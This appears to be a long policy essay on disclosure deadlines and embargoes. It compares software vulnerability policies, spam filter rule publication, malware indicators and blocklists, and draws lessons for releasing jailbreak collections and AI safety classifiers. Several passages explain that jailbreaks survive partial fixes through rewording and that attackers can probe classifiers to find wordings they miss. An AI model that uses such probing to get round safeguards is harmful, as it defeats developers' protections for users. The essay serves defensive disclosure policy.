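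The figure is a poor measure of how often embargoes fail, because in many zero-day cases attackers found the flaw first and no researcher was keeping it secret. Judging an embargo requires knowing how often attackers find a flaw while a researcher and a vendor are keeping it secret, which is the chance of rediscovery that Rescorla tried to estimate. That chance seems to be rising, but the organisations that report a rise have not said by how much.

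### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Silvanovich (2026) announced new rules for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. The team was finding several flaws a week in programs where it had once found a few a year. AI had also made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaw, and had cut to almost nothing the time attackers need to work out a flaw from its patch.

The team still publishes details 90 days after reporting a bug, but this period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It no longer grants the 14-day grace period. It has also dropped a 2021 rule under which it held back details for 30 days after a timely patch to give people time to install it. Silvanovich argues that the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers could study the patch anyway. The new rule resembles one the team tried in 2020, under which details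 came out on day 90 whether a vendor fixed the bug in 20 days or 90 (Willis, 2020). Vendors that patch quickly are still better off, because their users have longer to update before the details come out.

Vendors persuaded Project Zero not to move straight to a 30-day deadline. They warned that attackers would learn about unpatched flaws while vendors were still improving their procedures. They also said that vendors who could not meet the deadline might stop trying, and that a strict deadline would lead vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. Anyone setting an embargo on a jailbreak collection could run into the same problems.

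Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a bigger cut to the company's own 90-day disclosure window. The change applies to flaws that Claude models find in other people's software and that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic gives the same main reason as Project Zero, which is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else using another model. The company had based the 90-day window on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, which it no longer believes.

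OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, does not commit to "strict publication timelines". OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor does not respond or has not acted diligently, or publication is essential to protect the public. OpenAI can therefore give a small volunteer project more time. But vendors cannot tell when OpenAI will publish, so the policy puts less pressure on them than a fixed deadline would.

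| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual deadline** | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days for the two most serious grades, 45 for the rest | None |
| **More time for the vendor** | Only in rare cases, which it records publicly | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | At OpenAI's discretion |
| **Flaw already under attack** | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more possible | May publish without consent |
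| **Wait between patch and full details** | No separate wait | Usually 30 days, down from 45 | No set period |

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree on two points that matter for AI safety artifacts. Anthropic gives vendors longer for less serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects this because a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but not how soon an attacker will find it. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also explains that Anthropic still waits after a patch so that users can install it. Project Zero thinks this wait has lost its value. If Project Zero is right about attackers, the extra 30 days mostly inconvenience defenders who lack the time to reverse-engineer patches.

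Fixed disclosure rules still need exceptions. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years. The longest kept Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, under embargo for 216 days. Project Zero will continue to consider exceptions for hardware, and Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for faults in shared technical standards, because such problems cannot be repaired in a month.

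Anthropic has already had trouble keeping to its own deadlines. When it announced shorter ones, it admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day limit without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Publishing on time is hard for the holder too when thousands of flaws come due and most have no patch. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, according to its public dashboard, though that share will probably grow because some of the reports were recent. Vendors who learn that deadlines slip have less reason to patch quickly.

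### Embargoes and the flood of AI-found bugs

People who receive vulnerability reports have begun to ask whether embargoes are worth the effort. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) opened the debate in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, which keep a report secret for at most 90 days. Researchers using language models were sending an "unending deluge" of reports, and Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find the flaws AI had found, and to stop handling them in secret.

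In a second message the next day, Stanley wrote that the flood of reports was causing coordinators who tried to manage them all in private to make more mistakes, some of which broke embargoes early. Developers who were supposed to keep the details secret were using public AI services to write fixes, and the operators of some services may train later models on what users type. Stanley added that if a project made a report public on arrival, its whole community could help with the fix.

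Colleagues gave Stanley several reasons to keep the existing system. Some business contracts for AI services promise that the model will not learn from a customer's prompts. New material takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. Searching with AI is also still slow and expensive, so somebody else with the same tool could find a flaw only with enough time and money. Stanley doubted that all operators would keep their promises or that the six-month lag would last, but decided to continue using embargoes for now, only where necessary.

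The six-month estimate is informal, but it suggests that a short embargo can end before the embargoed information reaches a model through users' prompts. The argument about cost looks weaker since November, when two organisations that use AI to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale both said that rediscovery had become more likely.

Extra staff may help more than changing disclosure dates. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects with a single disclosure process. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. A university that plans to send a chatbot developer thousands of jailbreaks could also suggest fixes and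 agree on a pace first.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch

AI companies have taken coordinated disclosure as a model for their own field. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a similar process for developers to tell one another about serious risks in their models and how to reduce them. Much of coordinated disclosure should carry over to AI, but, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, disclosure deadlines for software rely on patches that remove the flaw completely.

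In the photo viewer, the fault lies in particular lines of code. An engineer can correct them and then open the malformed picture to see whether the attack still works. Patches sometimes fail, and Project Zero has seen several that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. A jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, because the weakness comes from what the model learned across its whole training. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, or adjust a classifier to block it, but the fix is often partial. Somebody may still get through by rewording the prompt, and the developer may not know how many rewordings still work.

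This makes it hard to tie an embargo to the repair. If publication has to wait until no version of the jailbreak works, it may never happen, but if it can go ahead as soon as the reported wording fails, readers may need only a few small changes to make the prompt work again. Silvanovich describes going back and forth with vendors over whether even an ordinary software bug counts as fixed, and Project Zero no longer makes publication depend on the answer. Counting the embargo from the day of the report would avoid the same argument over jailbreaks, but some close variants might still work on publication day. The holder could test for them shortly beforehand and leave out the prompts that remain easy to revive.

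## What happened when a spam filter published its rules?

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter whose developers publish its detection rules. Some of those rules kept working for months after publication, but by 2007 a major spam operation was using the filter to test its messages before sending them. Secret filters also became less effective as spammers adapted, sometimes within a week, so it is hard to tell how much harm publication did. Spam filters resemble AI safety classifiers more closely than software patches do, because a spammer whose message is blocked can reword it and try again.

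### How SpamAssassin scores a message

A SpamAssassin rule is a pattern to look for in an email, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a subject line in capitals. Each rule has a score, and the program marks a message as spam if the scores of the matching rules add up to more than a threshold, usually 5.0 (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*).

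Suppose a spammer sends a million people the same advertisement for fake watches. Three shared databases, called Razor2, DCC and Pyzor, hold fingerprints of known bulk mail, and the advertisement is in all of them. Safari Books Online's *Sample Rules* lists the default scores in version 2.63 of the filter, which has several sets for different configurations. With one of those sets, the total is just over the threshold:

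| Rule that matches | Score |
|---|---|
| Razor2 lists the message | 0.150 |
| Razor2 is more than 50% confident | 1.485 |
| DCC lists the message | 1.373 |
| Pyzor lists the message | 2.041 |
| **Total** | **5.049** |

If the spammer varies the text enough to escape any one of the three databases, the total score drops below 5 and the advertisement gets through. Anybody can work this out from the published scores, whereas a spammer facing a secret filter would learn only whether the advertisement had arrived.

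SpamAssassin publishes both its weights and its default threshold. However, mail server administrators can add their own rules, so the filter that checks a message may differ from the public one.

### Why the developers did not keep the rules secret

In *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, Apache SpamAssassin's developers explained why they published their rules. They accepted that some spammers, especially phishing gangs, read the rules, but thought that many did not. One rule looked for "My Wife, Jody", a phrase that had appeared in chain-letter scams since the 1990s. New spam still matched the rule after it had been public for years.

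Changing a message also takes work when a rule detects a quirk of the program that sent it. Most spammers use somebody else's program, so they have to wait for its author to notice the rule, remove the quirk and release an update. The filter's developers thought this could take several months. Many spammers kept old versions for years, and those with pirated copies could not easily update.

Publication also let more people test the rules, which often exposed weaknesses in rules that had worked perfectly on one person's mail. This testing depended on volunteers, and there were few of them. Togami (2011), in *Issue #2* of a SpamAssassin newsletter, complained that only about 12 participants were running the nightly tests used to set the scores. Together they had 460,000 spam messages and 250,000 legitimate ones, but too few from people who were not technical or did not write in English.

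Finally, the developers doubted that secrecy would work. Spammers had begun adding random text to their messages, and the developers assumed that the target was Razor and the other open databases. Then Justin Mason, one of the developers, found the manual for a spam program called Send-Safe. The manual named AOL, a large email provider that ran a similar system in secret, and did not mention the open databases. In *Spam* (2004), a post on the blog jmason.ie, Mason explained that spammers could get past AOL's system by opening an ordinary AOL account, sending test messages to it, and changing them until one arrived.

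In a discussion of secrecy on Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* page, Mason agreed that publication was a problem but pointed out that the foundation behind the project required open development. Mason would still have kept information secret if prosecutors needed it to convict a major spammer, but thought secrecy was not worth much if it would only improve filtering at a few sites for a few months, partly because somebody else might discover the same thing.

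### How long published rules lasted

Mason tested the effect of publication on one rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). The rule detected an unusual format in the line of text that separates the parts of a multipart email. It matched about 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code repository in May 2004 and was in a full release that September. Mason plotted its matches from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about as effective during the four months when it was visible only in the repository. Its effectiveness declined slowly after the release, but it still caught a good portion of spam eight months later.

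Mason had chosen this rule to show that a very successful one *could* last, so it may not be typical. On the *Rules Project* page, another contributor, Loren Wilton, wrote that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours of its text being posted on the users' mailing list, and was almost useless within a week. Yet rules that anybody could download from the project's site kept working, which Wilton found strange. Perhaps the people who wrote spam programs read the mailing list but did not bother with the repository. If so, the effect of publication depends partly on where the material appears.

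Other explanations are possible. People tend to post a rule when they are receiving a lot of one kind of spam, and that burst may have been about to end anyway. A posting also prompts many administrators to install the rule at once, which blocks much more of the spammer's mail. Wilton gave no data that would help choose between these explanations.

A later case also suggests that spammers respond quickly. Togami wrote a rule for spam that hid its links behind Google's stored copies of web pages, and described it on a public blog in December 2010. In tests, the rule matched 1% to 4% of spam and no legitimate mail. By late January the pattern had disappeared, although hiding links this way still worked. Togami suspected that spammers had learned of the rule and changed the form of their links.

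Guerra and colleagues looked at far more rules. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that one archive collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules about a message's content, because they could not reconstruct old blocklists. For each message, they counted the release with the most matching rules as the best filter. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

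This looks like a rapid response to publication, but it could have happened without one. The developers had written the new rules by studying spam from 2006, so the rules would suit that year's spam best. The archive also changed. It collects spam through *traps*, which are addresses that nobody uses for real mail. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, reports that one trap accepted mail to a wildcard address and took in more and more spam during 2006, most of it duplicates. The archive's owner disabled that trap after 2006. If release 3.2.0 was especially good at catching the trap's spam, its lead would have shrunk even if no spammer had changed anything.

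The effect also varied a great deal from one rule to another. Guerra and colleagues compared how common each feature was in spam before and after the release that first detected it:

| Feature of the message | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
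| Sending computer gives four numbers as its name | 2% | 9% |

Spammers could easily stop writing in capitals, but they may have had less control over how the computers sending their spam identified themselves, especially once they were using other people's infected machines.

Pu and Webb had studied the same question in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). Of the 495 features they tracked, 48% died out, 13% persisted and the rest followed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on a different set of 169,274 messages and found that 51% died out and 31% persisted. The two extinction figures are not strictly comparable, because Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the features. Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, which also counted a feature as extinct if it had hardly ever appeared.

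### Testing spam on the public filter

In 2004 the technology site Slashdot picked up an article that described a new anti-spam technique and quoted Mason. One reader predicted that spammers would get a copy of the software and test their countermeasures in private. Mason replied that they could already test against secret filters. Both were right, but testing in private is easier, and spam operations later automated it.

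In October 2007 a burst of spam promoted Ron Paul, a candidate for US president. Stewart (2007), in *Inside the "Ron Paul" Spam Botnet*, traced it to a system called Reactor Mailer and obtained the software from the server that ran it. The software let customers check a message's SpamAssassin score before sending it. Stern (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, estimates that the system sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak, or as many as 80 billion messages a day.

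In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues found the same thing in another large operation. In August 2010 they gained access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of infected computers that by one estimate had sent 46.5% of all spam at its peak. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, which automatically scored every new message, and the customer could adjust the message until it passed.

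This weakens two of the filter developers' reasons for openness. It no longer mattered that most spammers did not keep track of the filter's rules, because the maker of a spam program could do it for them. Slow updates to spam software also mattered less, because Reactor Mailer's customers logged in to a website instead of installing a program, so its makers could update it for everyone at once.

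Neither study measured how much the testing helped. Mail servers accepted only about 30% of Cutwail's messages, but most of the failures came from invalid addresses, and only 3.5% of servers reported that they had flagged the content. Many filters check a message after the server has accepted it, so the spammer would not have known if they blocked it.

### Reading the rules or noticing the blocks?

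Rules are usually published and put to use at the same time, and spammers may respond to either. To separate the two effects, the developers could have written 100 rules, published 50 chosen at random, and used the other 50 only on a hosted service. All 100 would have blocked spam, so if the published rules had lost effectiveness faster, the difference would have shown how much publication helped spammers. Nobody ran such a test, and none of the SpamAssassin studies has a group of secret rules for comparison.

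Spammers adapted to the filters at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, without reading any published rules. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes two ways they disguised words. In 2003, 5% of spam to Hotmail replaced letters with the codes that web pages use for them. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so it was easy to detect. Spammers gave it up soon after Hotmail and others began to catch it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. The other trick was to break words up with invisible tags. It had many variants, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

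Hotmail did not publish its rules, yet Goodman and colleagues found that spammers could adapt within a week of a new technique going live, by sending messages to their own Hotmail accounts and checking which ones arrived. Mason's public rule declined much more slowly, but that doesn't mean secrecy made things worse for Hotmail, which had hundreds of millions of users and so gave spammers far more to gain by beating its filter. Mason suspected that SpamAssassin's rule had survived partly because spammers cared more about AOL.

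Secret filters may also have affected the data on public ones. Pu and Webb found that spammers gradually used fewer web-page tricks to disguise words from the end of 2003, and attributed this to filters. Guerra and colleagues note that SpamAssassin's rules against such tricks first appeared in a release in 2004, and take this as support for that explanation. But the decline began before the release, so unless spammers had seen the rules in the repository, something else must have started it. Hotmail's filter is a plausible candidate.

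Mail operators can also limit what spammers notice. In a 2009 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one operator pointed out that rejecting spam with a readable error gives the spammer "instant confirmation" of whether a campaign is working. The alternative, dropping the message silently, is bad for legitimate senders whose mail disappears. An AI company has a similar choice about how much to tell a user whose request its classifier blocks.

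Mason's answer was to publish new rules faster. Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* describes one set of rules, since retired, that came directly from the project's spam traps and changed every four hours. The main project still issues continuous updates, but by mid-2026 it rated its own activity as low to moderate. Frequent updates reduce the drawbacks of a short embargo. If a rule will be nearly useless in a month whether or not it is public, its owner can withhold it for that month and then publish it with little loss. But outsiders could not test the rule while it was still useful.

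### What large mail providers keep secret

The largest email providers publish very little about how their filters weigh evidence. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the kinds of evidence Google uses, including the sender's internet address, whether the sender has proved its identity, and what users mark as spam. It gives no weights or thresholds. In Microsoft's *A quick overview of Outlook.com Hotmail sender support*, an employee offers enough detail to be helpful without giving "too many clues to malicious senders".

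Email providers do publish what they expect from legitimate senders. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* states that since May 2025, anyone who sends more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts has had to meet three technical standards for proving where mail comes from. Yahoo has similar requirements for bulk senders but refuses to specify how many messages count as bulk. Spam Resource's *Yahoo Sender Hub now with Insights* (2025) reports that Yahoo now shows approved senders how often users complain about their mail, if they send more than a minimum volume, which Yahoo also keeps secret. A company could likewise keep its safety classifier's weights private while showing customers how often the classifier blocks their users.

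Accusations of bias are hard to settle when a filter's rules are secret. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned Google that it might be breaking consumer law if Gmail's filters kept political messages from people who expected them. Communications Daily's *FTC Warns Google About Alleged Partisan Email Filtering* (2025) reports that the warning followed newspaper claims that Gmail was stopping Republican fundraising emails but not Democratic ones. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam. Outsiders can send test messages to Gmail accounts and record where they land, but they cannot inspect the filter to find out why.

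## What happened when malware signatures and blocklists were published?

Security companies list the addresses and files that attackers use, and share the lists with customers or the public. Most entries go out of date quickly. In a Dutch study of government network traffic, four in five of the listed items found in the traffic had stopped appearing before customers received the list, so publication cannot have driven those attackers away. Some attackers have changed their tools after public exposure, usually with little effort. Keeping some blocklists secret did more visible damage, because outsiders could not read the lists and wrongful entries stayed in force.

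### What a list contains, and what a change costs

A detection signature is a pattern that security software uses to recognise malware (harmful software) or a known kind of attack. Many signatures are rules written in YARA, a language for describing what to look for in a file. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives a joke rule for a "Time-Wasting Virus" as an example. The rule matches any file that contains "Just one more coffee" or either of two other phrases, so the virus's author could evade it by rewording all three. Better rules look for something harder to change, such as a sequence of the program's instructions.

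An *indicator of compromise* (IOC) is a trace that ties a file or a network connection to a known attack, such as a server's numerical internet address, a domain name, or a file's *hash*, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so an attacker can defeat a hash indicator with almost no effort. (Image-matching classifiers avoid this by recognising near-copies.) Addresses are also easy to replace. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which spammers used 66% of their addresses for a single day.

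Attackers often notice a block even when the blocklist is private, because victims stop reaching the blocked site. Publishing a malware signature reveals more than publishing a blocklist, because the signature shows attackers which feature of the malware to change.

### Snort's 30-day delay

Snort is a free program that inspects network traffic and raises an alarm when something matches a rule. Its makers have long released new rules to paying users first and to everybody else after a fixed delay. In March 2005 the delay was five days, and Martin Roesch, the founder of Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, told users on a mailing list that this meant exactly 120 hours.

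Cisco later bought Sourcefire, and the delay grew to 30 days. Snort (2015) described the arrangement in a blog post about a new licence and added an exception for rules labelled "limited", which would go only to subscribers, with no plan to release them to anyone else. A message to Snort's mailing list in June 2022 quoted the project's website, which listed the same 30-day delay and a separate set of community rules available to anyone.

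| User | Ordinary subscriber rules | "Limited" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscriber | On the day of release | On the day of release, in a form people cannot read |
| Registered user, free | 30 days later | Never |
| Unregistered user | Never; community rules only | Never |

Almost all of the limited rules were to cover zero-day flaws. A readable rule for such a flaw could help criminals find it, which is probably why Snort ships these rules in a protected format. Snort also gave a commercial reason, which was that subscribers had until then been paying for little more than an earlier release date and the company wanted to offer them something extra. In 2024, Snort still warned registered users on a sign-in page that they would not get some content "even after the 30 day delay".

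The schedule works well administratively. The delay starts on the day of release and is the same length for every ordinary rule, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular rule is ready. Anyone running an embargo on jailbreaks could copy that. But the limited rules show how easily the holder of an expiring embargo can add a category that never expires.

The case that the delay keeps rules away from attackers is much weaker. In 2015 a business subscription cost $399 for each sensor, which a criminal group could easily afford. A subscriber could test attacks against the rules in private, as spam operations did with SpamAssassin, and see which attacks raised an alarm without reading the rules. Snort's announcement gives no figures on whether delayed rules stay effective for longer.

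Registered users, who do not pay, have to wait for new Snort rules. Attackers who exploit a flaw after its patch is released often do so within a month. If Snort issued a rule to paying subscribers on the day of the patch, a registered user who was slow to install the patch would spend that month with neither the patch nor the rule.

### Had the attackers already left?

US officials have argued that publishing indicators "imposes costs" on foreign hackers, who have to replace whatever was exposed. Bouwman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether attackers abandon addresses and files after publication. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the period after publication, which cannot show whether attackers were already abandoning them.

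The researchers worked with an organisation that kept a year of traffic records, from September 2023 to September 2024, for several government networks. The organisation searched the records for indicators from two leading commercial vendors, which had published 12 million and 224 million indicators in that year. Only about 248,000 appeared in the records, nearly all from the smaller list. The main analysis covered the 50 days before and after each indicator's publication, and the researchers repeated it with periods of 10, 100 and 150 days.

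In the main analysis, 81% of these indicators did not appear after publication. Activity peaked about 30 days before publication, and half of the indicators last appeared at least 27 days before it. Customers could have caught all of an indicator's activity as it happened only if the indicator first appeared after publication, and only 1.2% did.

The 81% depends partly on the period chosen. Within ten days on either side of publication, about two thirds of the indicators appeared on or after the publication date, because such a short period leaves out everything attackers had dropped earlier. Within 100 days on either side, that share fell back to about a fifth.

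Publication seemed to have a weak effect. In a simple comparison, an indicator's chance of appearing on any given day was about 16 percentage points lower after publication than before. When Bouwman and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between indicators and for trends that affected all of them, the drop shrank to 3.2 points. Publication explained only about 8% of the variation in when a given indicator appeared. Even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect, since activity was already falling before the publication date. Only a randomised test could settle how much of the drop was due to publication.

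The study has other limits. An address that disappeared from these government networks may have stayed in use against banks or small firms, and some of the matches were probably innocent traffic. "Publication" here meant release to paying customers, so many of the attackers may never have seen the lists. Posting them on a public website could have had a larger effect.

However, half of a small group of 92 newly registered domains were still appearing 28 days or more after publication. The attackers using these domains either did not know that vendors had listed them or did not care.

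For indicators like most of those in the study, an embargo would prevent little harm. The danger of publishing an address fades when its owner stops using it, often within weeks and without any repair. A delay would also make a feed that is already late even worse at stopping attacks in progress, though customers could still use old indicators to search their records for past break-ins.

The finding does not apply well to jailbreaks. Attackers replace an address because replacing it is easy and keeping it is risky, but someone with a working prompt has no such reason to give it up.

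### Attackers who changed after exposure

Some attackers react to publication. SC Media describes a hacking group called Promethium, or StrongPity, that registered new domains two weeks after the research group Citizen Lab exposed its malware. As more reports came out, the group switched to new addresses, renamed files and disguised its code a little, with minimal effort. The timing suggests that the group was reacting to the reports, but it may have been reacting to security companies, which would have started blocking the old domains around then.

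Attackers may also respond before publication. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that hackers now expect exposure and routinely replace their addresses. In their data, indicators from financially motivated criminals typically first appeared 16 days before publication and last appeared 12 days before it. If hackers replace addresses because they expect to be listed, publishing lists does create extra work for them, but comparing the days before and after publication would not reveal it.

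The most direct evidence that attackers use published lists is that some malware checks a public list of internet addresses used by *sandboxes*, the isolated test machines on which security companies run suspicious files to see what they do. If the malware finds that it is running at one of these addresses, it stops, so analysts can't observe its behavior. Galloway, Chang and colleagues, in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, searched 90 days of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, for three sandbox addresses and found 874 files that contained them. One kind of malware reportedly downloads the list again each time, so it gets any updates.

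This list has stayed useful because the security companies seldom change their addresses. The average address had been in use for 93 to 954 days, depending on which of the five listed companies it belonged to. Several of the companies told Galloway and colleagues that the addresses were difficult to replace. Attackers change their own addresses within days, so a list of those soon goes out of date, but a list of sandbox addresses can help attackers for years. Knowledge of a safety classifier's weaknesses may similarly stay useful to attackers if the developer can remove those weaknesses only by retraining the model.

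### Who repairs a public rule?

Defenders benefit from a published rule only if somebody uses it, and somebody has to fix its faults for it to improve. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most were copies. Grouping nearly identical rules left about 94,400 distinct ones, roughly one for every 89 collected.

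Most copies of the rules were old. Half of the projects had not changed for at least 782 days, and a rule typically took 4.2 years to spread from its first project to another. When an author corrected a rule, the copies in other projects kept the error. Just ten authors accounted for 80% of the rules' adoption.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues ran widely shared malware detection rules on 4,026 malicious files and 2,000 harmless ones. Many matched nothing or raised too many false alarms, although the rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 on a program that checks how well rules are written. One rule, meant to find a common way of encoding data, raised 1,337 false alarms and was very slow, but people had kept copying it.

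Public rules also appeared at very different speeds. One for WannaCry, ransomware that made headlines around the world, appeared the day the malware became known. The first rule for Emotet, which criminals often use to install other malware, took 1,236 days, and the first for the similar QakBot took more than 12 years. The researchers dated these rules from file names and programmers' notes, so they may have missed earlier rules under other names. The study also leaves out private collections, and at least one company that publishes its own rules kept them up to date.

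These results weaken the argument that publication brings scrutiny. Anyone could have tested the faulty rules, but few people had a reason to, and there was no way to push a correction to the copies. A university that releases a jailbreak collection after an embargo would need to pay someone to maintain it. Otherwise, developers might still be testing their models on the first version years later. The study did not examine whether malware authors read the rules, so it cannot show whether publishing them helped attackers.

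Private sharing also has gaps. Galloway and colleagues wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and reported back when anyone ran them, then sent one to each of 30 security vendors. About two thirds of the vendors analysed the program, but only 17% passed on what they had learned, and just two helped get a domain shut down. Information often took hours or days to move between companies, partly because a vendor that waits can keep its own feed exclusive for longer, which is much the same commercial motive as Snort's. Depending on the experiment, some internet services blocked the programs' domains within about a day, while shutting a domain down took 8 to 11 days.

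### Phishing lists

Delays like these matter a great deal for phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a delivery company to steal passwords. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) checked every half hour whether 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry reporting service still worked. Half stopped working within 5.46 hours of detection. The average lifespan was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks.

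Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, caught 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days. By then, about 84% of the sites had gone down. Holding back a phishing list for even one day would therefore remove most of its value. Lee and colleagues also found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with about two hours for those that hardly changed. They take this as a sign that changing helps a site survive, but a site that lasts 17 days also has far more time to change.

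Google distributes its blocklist as hashes. A browser can hash the address a user is about to visit and look for a match, but nobody can simply read the addresses off the list. Criminals can still check whether their own sites are on it, so the hashes mainly stop other people from using the list as a directory of malicious sites.

A directory of phishing sites could be useful to criminals because many of the sites are ordinary websites that someone has broken into, and another criminal could probably do the same. The Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Evil Searching*, on research by Tyler Moore and a colleague, reports that attackers had taken over the host machine in 75.8% of phishing attacks. About 10% of these machines were broken into again within four weeks, and about 20% within six months. The six-month figure was nearly 50% where there were signs that criminals had found the machine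 through a search engine.

The researchers then found that machines on PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, were slightly *less* likely to be broken into again. Publication may have helped some criminals find targets, but according to Light Blue Touchpaper it did more to get the sites fixed. The sites were not listed at random, so other differences between listed and unlisted sites may have contributed. The benefit also depends on the owner being willing and able to repair the fault, as the company behind a hosted chatbot may be.

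### Secret blocklists

In Italy, companies that own the rights to football matches can report internet addresses to a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Nobody reviews the reports first. The communications regulator, AGCOM, does not publish the list of blocked addresses and has reportedly refused several formal requests for it. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, describes two mistaken blocks. In February 2024 the platform blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many others, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October it blocked Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

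People noticed those mistakes without seeing the blocklist. To look for smaller ones, Sommese and colleagues used a copy leaked on GitHub. The person who posted it claimed the data was random, so the researchers checked the entries against two websites that show whether an address is blocked. The copy turned out to be genuine. It contained 10,918 IP addresses, only 152 of which had been removed from the list by June 2025. The researchers found that the blocks had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites unrelated to streaming.

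Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked address has been able to ask AGCOM to unblock it. But owners can appeal only if they know about the block, and a small business abroad might never learn why it had lost its Italian customers. Pirates find out at once because they lose their viewers during a match. The study found signs that they had moved to new addresses, so keeping the list secret probably hid it more from owners blocked by mistake than from pirates.

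The original mistakes came from blocking addresses that many websites share. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that similar blocks during Spanish matches affected at least 5.8% of the popular domains OONI tested. Publishing the list would not have prevented the mistakes, but it would have made it easier to find them and have them corrected.

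Germany's copyright blocklist belongs to a private body, the CUII, whose members include internet providers and rights holders. The CUII told heise online that publishing the list would encourage piracy and help the sites' owners get around the blocks (*Why a student is campaigning for more transparency when blocking domains*). A student who calls himself Damian obtained a leaked copy and, with friends, set up a website that checks the blocks automatically. TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked Pirate Sites* (2024) reported that the list had 122 domains that August.

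The student counted 41 sites that should no longer have been on the list, including some that had been there wrongly for two years. After he and a journalist asked questions, providers unblocked 39. Many of the blocked sites had already shut down, so the practical harm was probably small. But the CUII's code requires rights holders to check regularly that each block is still justified, and they apparently had not done so for about a third of the list. An expiring embargo could have revealed this without a leak. For example, if the CUII had to publish every entry after a year, the errors that lasted two years would have been discovered much sooner.

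In the Netherlands, outsiders could read a blocklist without a leak. The industry group NLconnect compiled a spreadsheet of websites that internet providers might have to block under EU sanctions on Russian propaganda, and warned that it had not vetted the entries. TorrentFreak's *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* found that the list included ShareChat, a large Indian social network, and the Chinese network Weibo. The provider Ziggo was already using the list.

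A service that looks up one entry at a time is a compromise between a secret list and a public one. AGCOM introduced such a service in 2025. Website owners can use it to confirm a suspected block, but it is much less useful for auditing the whole list. The site requires visitors to prove they are human, so Sommese and colleagues had to check 7,624 addresses by hand, and they knew which addresses to try only because of the leak. An AI company could offer a similar service for the phrases its chatbot refuses, but it would have to limit the number of queries, or attackers could use it to find wordings that are not on the list.

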